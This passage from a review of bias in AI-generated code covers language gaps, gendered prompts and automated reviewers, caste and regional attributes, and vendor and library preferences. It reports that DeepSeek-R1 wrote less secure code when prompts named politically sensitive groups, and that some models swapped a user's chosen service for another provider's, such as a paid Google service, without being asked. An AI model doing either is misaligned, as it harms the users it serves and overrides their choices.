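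The gaps are much larger in languages with less text online. Tokumasu and colleagues translated the problems into these languages by machine and had no native speakers to check them, but poor translation can't be the main cause of the gaps, because GPT-4o solved 23% of the easiest problems in Bulgarian and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 93% from the same text. They suggest that Bulgarian may split into more tokens than Slovak or Finnish, which could make it harder to process. Yet Bulgarian was DeepSeek's best of the five languages at every level of difficulty, so any such effect must depend on the model.

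A model's overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work with prompts in a particular language. On the easiest problems, the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 differed by two points with English prompts and by seventy with Bulgarian ones.

### Comments that colleagues can read

Developers need code that passes tests and that other people can understand and maintain. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,500 code comments written by five open models in English, Dutch, Chinese, Greek and Polish. Language errors, such as bad grammar, were up to 15.1 times as common in the other languages as in English. Errors about what the code does also increased, but by less.

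Automatic scoring often missed these problems. Some widely used scores could not reliably separate a correct comment from random noise, and they tended to be too high for languages other than English. Language models used as judges agreed with people more often but still missed important errors of language and meaning. A company that relies on such scores could release a model without noticing that it writes poor Greek.

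The five models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones probably write better Greek, though they may still write too much English. Afrin and colleagues found that their models often mixed English with the language of the prompt in comments and in messages to users. Translating a function's name and parameters into Italian influenced the language of the code somewhat but did not make it consistent.

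### Translation and multilingual training

Developers can translate a request into English before giving it to the model. In Wang and colleagues' study, translating with an outside tool such as Google Translate cut the average gap between English and Chinese from 17.2% to 3.8%. Having the coding model translate its own prompt lowered performance by 62.3%. The models were base versions without instruction tuning, so they were probably bad translators.

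That warning no longer applies to every model. In one of the tests by Tokumasu and colleagues, GPT-4o translated AtCoder problems from Japanese or Chinese into English and then solved them. Translating the problems changed its scores by between −2.6 and +4.5 percentage points.

The next table shows the median change in score, in percentage points, after machine translation into English. It separates the models the researchers ran themselves (Llama and two sizes of Qwen) from those they used over the internet (GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2).

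| Problems | Models run locally | Models used online |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder | +3.2 | −5.3 |
| LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview questions | +6.3 | +6.2 |
| BigCodeBench | +0.2 | +2.4 |

Translation helps most when a model is weak in the original language. Qwen2.5 Coder 14B solved 49.7% of AtCoder's second-easiest problems in Japanese and 75.7% after Google translated them into English. A model that already handles Japanese well gains less and can fail problems that the translation garbles.

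Tokumasu and colleagues attribute the losses on AtCoder to its long, story-like problems, which have a median of 12 sentences compared with LeetCode's 5. In one problem, two birthday guests share a cake cut into 16 slices, and neither may take two adjacent slices. DeepSeek-V3.2 also applied the rule to the leftover slices, so it rejected valid arrangements.

This explanation is incomplete. DeepSeek's score on the hardest problems fell from 58.2% in Chinese to 25.9% when DeepL, a translation service, translated them into English. GPT-4o lost only 1.1 points on the same translations, so the translations must have kept most of the information needed to solve the problems.

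A company that trains models can reduce the language gap in the model itself. Wang and colleagues built a set of 91,766 English and Chinese programming requests with answers and used it for instruction tuning. The tuning narrowed the gap by up to 84% and raised pass rates by 31% to 46%. They tested only those two languages, so it is unclear how much developers who write prompts in Thai or Finnish would gain, or how much data each extra language would need.

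### Gendered prompts and automated review

Two developers can also word the same request differently in the same language. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* reports three small studies by researchers in Berlin on whether differences between men's and women's wording affect the code.

The researchers first collected 746 real prompts from 15 men and 13 women. The women used more personal pronouns and hedges, and often began requests with "can you", but the differences were slight. A classifier trained to guess the writer's gender was right about 62% of the time on new prompts, compared with 58% for always guessing "man". The researchers then gave 34 of the prompts to seven models and found no difference in the quality of the code.

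In the second study, 59 people solved programming tasks with a language model of their choice. One task's instructions were an audio recording, so that participants couldn't paste them into the prompt. Women's and men's programs passed the tests at similar rates, but language models reviewing the programs approved 70.6% of the women's submissions and 62.9% of the men's. The gap was 2.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models, 4.1 for OpenAI's, 10.4 for DeepSeek's and 16.4 for Llama models run by the hosting company Groq. Only the gap for the Llama models was statistically significant on its own.

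This is weak evidence of bias in the reviewers. The 1,067 reviews cover only 97 programs, about 39 of them by women, and reviews of the same program are not independent. (The paper's code quality table lists 58 programs by women and 39 by men, but the numbers of reviews imply the reverse.) The men and women also wrote different programs, and the women's may have been better in ways the tests did not measure. A clearer test would show each reviewer identical code, once under a man's name and once under a woman's.

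In the third study, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. "Male" prompts used adjectives about performance and efficiency, "female" prompts used adjectives about clarity and collaboration, and others were neutral. Some versions also introduced the user as Jack or Sarah. For every version, between 54% and 57% of the programs passed their tests. The "female" prompts led to longer code that scored higher for maintainability, while the "male" and neutral prompts led to more compact code with better PyLint scores.

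The difference in style may have little to do with gender. "Clear" and "efficient" are instructions about code, and a model that writes longer code when asked for clarity is doing what the user wanted. The practical risk is that women get wordier code without asking for it, but the 34 real prompts showed no sign of that.

### Political and regional terms in the prompt

The place or group named in a prompt may affect the security of the code. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. It found that R1's code was often as good as that of other leading models, but had more vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

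According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the team combined 50 programming tasks with 121 sets of added words and ran each combination five times. They scored each of the 30,250 results from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Some additions were ordinary, such as "for a financial institution", and others described the user as an organization run by Uyghurs or by Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

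Lawfare reports that 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerabilities when nothing was added to the prompt, compared with 16% for a Western open model. The share rose to 27% when the prompt specified an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 sometimes refused the request. The vulnerabilities included passwords or keys written directly into the code and unsafe handling of users' input.

If each set of words covered 250 programs, the rise of 8 percentage points is about 20 programs. Among 121 sets, a few would differ that much by chance, so a consistent rise across all the political terms would be stronger evidence than the Tibetan example alone. That example also changes both the region and the type of system, and code for an industrial control system may be harder to secure in any region. Comparing it with the same system in another region would separate the two effects.

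These figures come from one company's tests of one model and do not establish a cause. Training a model to avoid certain subjects might unintentionally disrupt its behaviour when those subjects come up in a programming request. Whatever the cause, a developer can leave a client's location and affiliation out of a prompt when the code doesn't depend on them.

### Sensitive attributes outside the United States

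Benchmarks for biased code mostly describe people in American terms, such as the four racial groups in Sun and colleagues' tasks. Solar's seven sensitive attributes do not include nationality or disability, but the 2023 tests with loaded function names included disability, and the crime data that Bui and colleagues used has a field for people born abroad. None of the benchmarks described here covers caste.

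Pandey and Chhetri (2026) studied what such lists miss in Nepal, which has more than 125 caste and ethnic groups. They wrote over 2,400 pairs of English sentences, each with a Nepali stereotype and a statement that counters it. In one pair, the stereotype is that men of the Tharu ethnic group are suited to farming and not to study, and the counterstatement is about their academic success. Other pairs concern religion, region, and discrimination against Dalits, the castes once treated as "untouchable".

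Pandey and Chhetri had seven models rate how far they agreed with each sentence and also complete open-ended ones. The models' average agreement scores were between 0.36 and 0.43, on a scale where 1 would mean always preferring the stereotype, but about 75% of their completions were stereotyped. A model's agreement score was a poor predictor of its completions, and the two often moved in opposite directions. Asking a coding model for its views on Dalits would therefore be a poor way to predict the hiring function it writes. The study did not test code, so the rate of caste bias in generated programs is still unknown.

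Even a separate list for each country may be too coarse. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people in five regions of India about everyday customs, such as when shops offer discounts. Of the 132 questions on which every region had a settled answer, all five regions gave the same answer to only 39.4%. The survey had five participants per region, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

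Eight recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave fully correct answers to questions about a named Indian region only 13.4% to 20.9% of the time. When a question did not name a region, they chose answers from North and Central India 30% to 40% more often than expected. A similar default in generated code could cause errors. For example, a program written to pay a festival allowance before Diwali would pay it at the wrong time in places where the main festival is Durga Puja or Pongal.

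### One benefits function in two countries

Suppose a public agency asks for a function that decides how much housing grant a household receives, and a model writes this:

```python
def housing_grant(person):
    if person.income > INCOME_LIMIT:
        return 0
    if person.caste == "Scheduled Caste":
        return 1500
    if person.birthplace != "this state":
        return 0
    return 1000
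```

A tester in the United States might check for bias by race, colour and national origin, which Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers in federally funded programmes, and by age and disability, which other federal laws cover. The function passes because it reads none of these fields. The birthplace rule would probably be illegal there for other reasons, but this test would not detect it.

A tester in India would use a different list of attributes. Article 15 of the constitution forbids the state to discriminate against citizens on grounds of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth. The same function would fail on both caste and place of birth, because changing either can change the grant.

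Only the birthplace rule is clearly a fault. Article 15 also allows special provisions for the Scheduled Castes, an official category that includes most Dalits, and the higher grant may be the purpose of the scheme. A repair agent that removed every use of a protected attribute would delete both rules and cut the grant for the people the scheme was meant to help. Rabbi and colleagues' Fairness Monitor Agent could make this mistake even without a legal list, because it restricts inputs by default.

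The agent would need information on which country's law applies, which attributes that law protects, and what the program's fields and codes mean. It would also need the scheme's exceptions, including whether each one lets an attribute raise or lower the grant. For example, "belonging to a Scheduled Caste may raise the grant but never lower it" is a better instruction than "caste is allowed", which would also permit a rule that refuses Dalits. The counterfactual test can check this with a small change. For caste, it fails only if the Scheduled Caste applicant gets less than the other applicant, while for religion, race, sex and birthplace it still requires equal amounts.

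The agency would have to supply most of this information, because the code doesn't contain it and a model may otherwise make American assumptions. The agency should also name likely proxies for caste, such as a surname or a village.

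## Preference for particular vendors, libraries and programming languages

When a developer asks for speech recognition without naming a service, the model chooses one, and it may choose the same one nearly every time. This bias affects different parties from social bias. Rival companies can lose sales, open-source projects can be left without users, and developers may end up paying for a service they never chose.

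A strong preference for a tool can be justified by its quality, price or even popularity, since other programmers will already know a popular tool. Race, by contrast, should never affect a loan decision. A fairer test than the strength of the preference is whether the model favours a tool when an alternative fits the stated task as well or better. For example, if a prompt asks for speech recognition that works offline, a model can pass by always picking the best offline tool, but not by repeatedly picking the same company's online service. Applying this test requires someone to judge how well each tool fits, and most studies have only counted how often models choose each one.

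### Cloud services and other providers

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, gave seven models 17,014 prompts in 30 scenarios, such as cloud hosting and sending email. For each scenario, they collected services from at least five providers. The prompts covered six kinds of task: writing new code, debugging, translating Python into Java, adding unit tests, adding functionality and removing dead code. Only the prompts for new code left the choice of service open, as the others began with code that already used one.

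For new code, they measured preference with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. If xᵢ is the number of times a model used provider i, with the n providers in order from least to most used,

G = Σ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

The index is 0 if a model uses every provider equally often. If it uses only one of n providers, the index is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 for four providers and 0.95 for twenty.

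The median was 0.80. Speech recognition was the most concentrated scenario, and 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's programs for it used Google's service. In the 15 scenarios where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all had a suitable service, only Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred Google to Amazon. The models rarely preferred Microsoft.

Popularity explains only part of the models' preference for particular vendors. Amazon has 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure has 23%, according to a report that Zhang and colleagues cite. Yet over 30% of the models' cloud-hosting programs used Amazon and only 2% used Azure. Amazon's lead may still be larger in public code than in sales, because companies keep much of their code private. The researchers could not check this because they had no access to the training data.

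The Gini index also treats equal use as the ideal, even when some services are better than others. The prompts for new code specified "open-source services", so a paid service would often have been a poor answer, but the study did not score the programs on whether they met this requirement.

The evidence of a fault is clearer where the user had already chosen a service. The models replaced it with another provider's service in 11,582 of 571,057 responses, or 2.0%. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When one of the researchers asked Gemini to debug a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool, Gemini rewrote it to use Google's paid service. In a small study, 87% of participants did not notice such a replacement and accepted the code.

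Some of the replacements may have been necessary. Translation into Java was one of the two tasks with the most replacements, and some of the Python services may have no Java version. Google received the largest share of the replacements, but only 14.9%, and the new providers did not match those the models favoured when writing code from scratch. This looks more like careless rewriting than a consistent preference for one vendor.

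Zhang and colleagues then tried seven prompts for reducing the bias. The table averages their results over the seven models.

| Added instruction | Gini index, new code | Services replaced in existing code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 30% |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.87 | 27% |
| A debiasing prompt from earlier research | 0.87 | 41% |
| Answer quickly | 0.87 | 44% |
| Be fair and objective | 0.87 | 44% |
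| Write several versions with different services | 0.76 | – |
| Do not change the service | – | 20% |
| Use this particular service | – | 10% |

(The 30% is far above the overall rate of 2% because the researchers deliberately included prompts that had already triggered replacements.)

As with sensitive attributes, a specific instruction worked much better than a general appeal to fairness. The general appeal made replacement more common. Asking for several versions lowers the index almost automatically because each version has to use a different service, but the user still has to choose between them.

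### Libraries and languages

A library is a package of ready-made code that a program can import. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks that called for a library without naming one. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. At least one model used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it.

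NumPy may still have been a reasonable choice in those 192 tasks, because a reference solution is only one way to solve a problem. The prompts also told the models to use an external library, although the results were similar with other wordings. The models used pandas, a library for handling tables, in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions. But the evidence that Polars deserved more use was its rapid growth in GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks and don't measure how well a library suits a task.

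The results on programming languages come closer to the test proposed above. Twist and colleagues asked models for the initial code of five projects for which Python is a poor choice because it runs slowly, including a trading platform that must respond very quickly. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. When the researchers asked the same models to rank languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. Using Python may be defensible, because "initial code" suggests a prototype and Python is good for prototypes.

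A model may also have a practical reason to avoid a language it writes badly. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 LeetCode problems in nine languages. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved at the first attempt in six of those languages.

| Model | Python | Java | Go | Rust | Erlang | Racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
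| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 71.2 | 24.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.9 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 51.8 | 1.3 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.9 | 65.9 | 55.9 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.0 | 45.5 | 39.2 | 24.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 Turbo | 37.0 | 32.6 | 33.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

GitHub has about 185,000 Python projects with more than 100 stars, 38,000 in Rust, 1,200 in Erlang and 450 in Racket. Performance does not fall smoothly with popularity, since DeepSeek-V3 did nearly as well in Go as in Python with a quarter as many projects to learn from. The collapse comes with the rarest languages. (The paper reports an average gap of 44.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 between popular and less popular languages, but its scores for the individual languages give 28.)

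Most of the failures in Erlang and Racket were programs that did not compile. A score of zero on 3,011 problems, a quarter of them easy, may partly reflect a formatting mistake that the models repeated in every answer. An agent could run the compiler and correct such errors, but these models had no chance to do so.

In a second experiment, which allowed corrections, Gu and colleagues had three coding tools, running Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-5, build 17 ordinary applications with six combinations of frameworks, the structures on which developers build applications. The researchers wrote no code and only passed error messages back to the tools. Popular combinations such as React with Express usually worked within one to three attempts. SolidJS with Actix, a newer combination based on Rust, often took more than five attempts or never worked. On more specialised systems, such as chatbots and databases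 spread over several machines, mainstream technologies typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while niche ones often needed five to ten.

These gaps make it harder to judge whether a model has picked the right language for a task. Erlang may suit a messaging server well, but a developer who depends on a model that can't write it is better off with another language. Choosing another language is then reasonable, and the bias lies in how unevenly the model has learned the languages.

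### Agents and existing projects

The models in these studies are now old, and more recent evidence shows preferences that are just as strong but favour established tools less. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), three Claude models worked as agents in four small new projects and answered requests such as "add user authentication". The models chose GitHub Actions for automated testing and release 94% of the time, and Stripe for payments 91% of the time. But for connecting a JavaScript project to a database, the oldest of the three models chose the established library Prisma 79% of the time, while the newest always chose Drizzle, which was released three years after Prisma.

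Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the prompts with Claude Fable 5. The agent wrote its own code instead of picking a tool in 21.4% of cases, about twice the 11% for the oldest model. In one case it built a substitute for the database service Supabase, explaining that only a person could create the required account. A closely related model, Opus 4.8, made the same choice as Fable about whether to use an outside tool 95% of the time, but about which tool to use only 80% of the time. Both studies come from Amplifying, a company that sells such measurements to tool vendors. Some categories had only about a dozen choices. Ong and Vikati also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a model picks a tool for its quality or because it appeared often in training.

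Most work takes place in projects where the tools are already chosen, which leaves less room for a model's preferences. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by five agents. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, far more than the models in the earlier tests, but added a new library to the project in only 1.3% of pull requests. Much of that variety probably comes from the 1,832 projects rather than the agents' preferences.

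*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) separates a model's own preferences from the influence of existing code for small matters of style, such as how to name a field. Four recent models made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs when the project contained no guidance. They followed the existing code when it consistently did the opposite, again in 359 of 360 runs. If the same is true of libraries, a model's preferences matter most at the start of a project, before anyone has chosen one.

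### The feedback argument

Gu and colleagues and Twist and colleagues both worry that these preferences reinforce themselves. The argument has four steps:

1. Models favour common tools and write better code with them.
2. Developers therefore adopt those tools more often than they would have otherwise.
3. Public code then contains more of those tools and less of their rivals.
4. The next models learn from that code and favour the same tools more strongly.

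The studies above support the claim about **models' choices**, with the exception of newer tools such as Drizzle.

The evidence on adoption is much weaker. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* reports that TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with stricter rules about data types, became the site's most-used language in August 2025. GitHub argues that these rules help AI write reliable code and that developers choose what works smoothly with AI. The number of TypeScript contributors rose by 66% in a year, but InfoQ (2026) notes that popular frameworks had also made TypeScript their default. GitHub sells a coding assistant, and its figures don't compare developers who use AI with similar ones who don't. TypeScript is also a poor example of AI entrenching the leading languages, because it overtook the two that were already on top, Python and JavaScript.

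AI adds to public code. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024) estimates that access to GitHub's Copilot raised open-source contributions by 28% to 40% before ChatGPT appeared, mostly through small changes to existing work. *Agentic Much?* (2026) traced when 26,883 GitHub projects adopted coding agents and found a fast rise between January 2025 and February 2026. Meanwhile, people write less for models to learn from. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) counted 986 new questions in September 2026 on Stack Overflow, the main site for programming questions, down from a peak of 207,000 a month in 2014. That decline began well before ChatGPT. These findings don't show that AI has narrowed the mix of tools.

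Whether a tool's share of public code carries over to the next model's output is conjecture, because companies choose and weight their training data. Models use Python more than its share of GitHub would predict, and Twist and colleagues suspect that this is because model developers already favour it in the training data. The switch from Prisma to Drizzle shows that a newer model can also drop an established tool. Gu and colleagues concede that how to separate AI's effect from the advantages popular tools already had is an open question.

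Researchers could use that switch to test whether agents influence which tools developers adopt. If agents do, Drizzle should have gained on Prisma faster after the new model's release among teams that rely on Claude than among similar teams that don't.

### Remedies

Older debiasing methods such as reweighing and separate thresholds are little help here because they work by equalising groups, and no law or shared moral principle requires software vendors to be selected at equal rates. There is also no agreed target for how often a model should choose each tool. Equal use would send developers to bad tools as often as good ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest matching real market shares, but that would preserve the position of today's leading companies and leave new products with almost no use. A target based on quality would require judging which tool is best for each task, and the answer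 would change as tools improve.

A developer can avoid much of the problem by naming the tool, or by asking for a comparison first and then telling the model which option to use. For agents, teams can put such choices in a file of standing instructions. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) is a plan, with no results yet, for testing how well this works with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, including whether banning a library works better than stating a preference.

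Looking up current information also helps when a model's memory is out of date. In *YUL* (2026), two agents wrote version numbers for GitHub Actions from memory, and each gave outdated ones in all 30 of its runs. In one example, they asked for version 4 of a component when version 7 was current. They rarely made this mistake with package tools that fetch the latest release automatically. Such tools only update a library the agent has already chosen, so the agent would have to search for alternatives before making that choice.

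The counterfactual test does apply to vendor preference. A tester could describe two services by their price, features and limits, ask the model to choose one for a given task, and then swap the names without changing the descriptions. If the choice follows the name instead of the description, the preference doesn't come from the stated facts. The name may still convey relevant information, such as a vendor's record of reliability, so the descriptions would have to include whatever a careful buyer would want to know.
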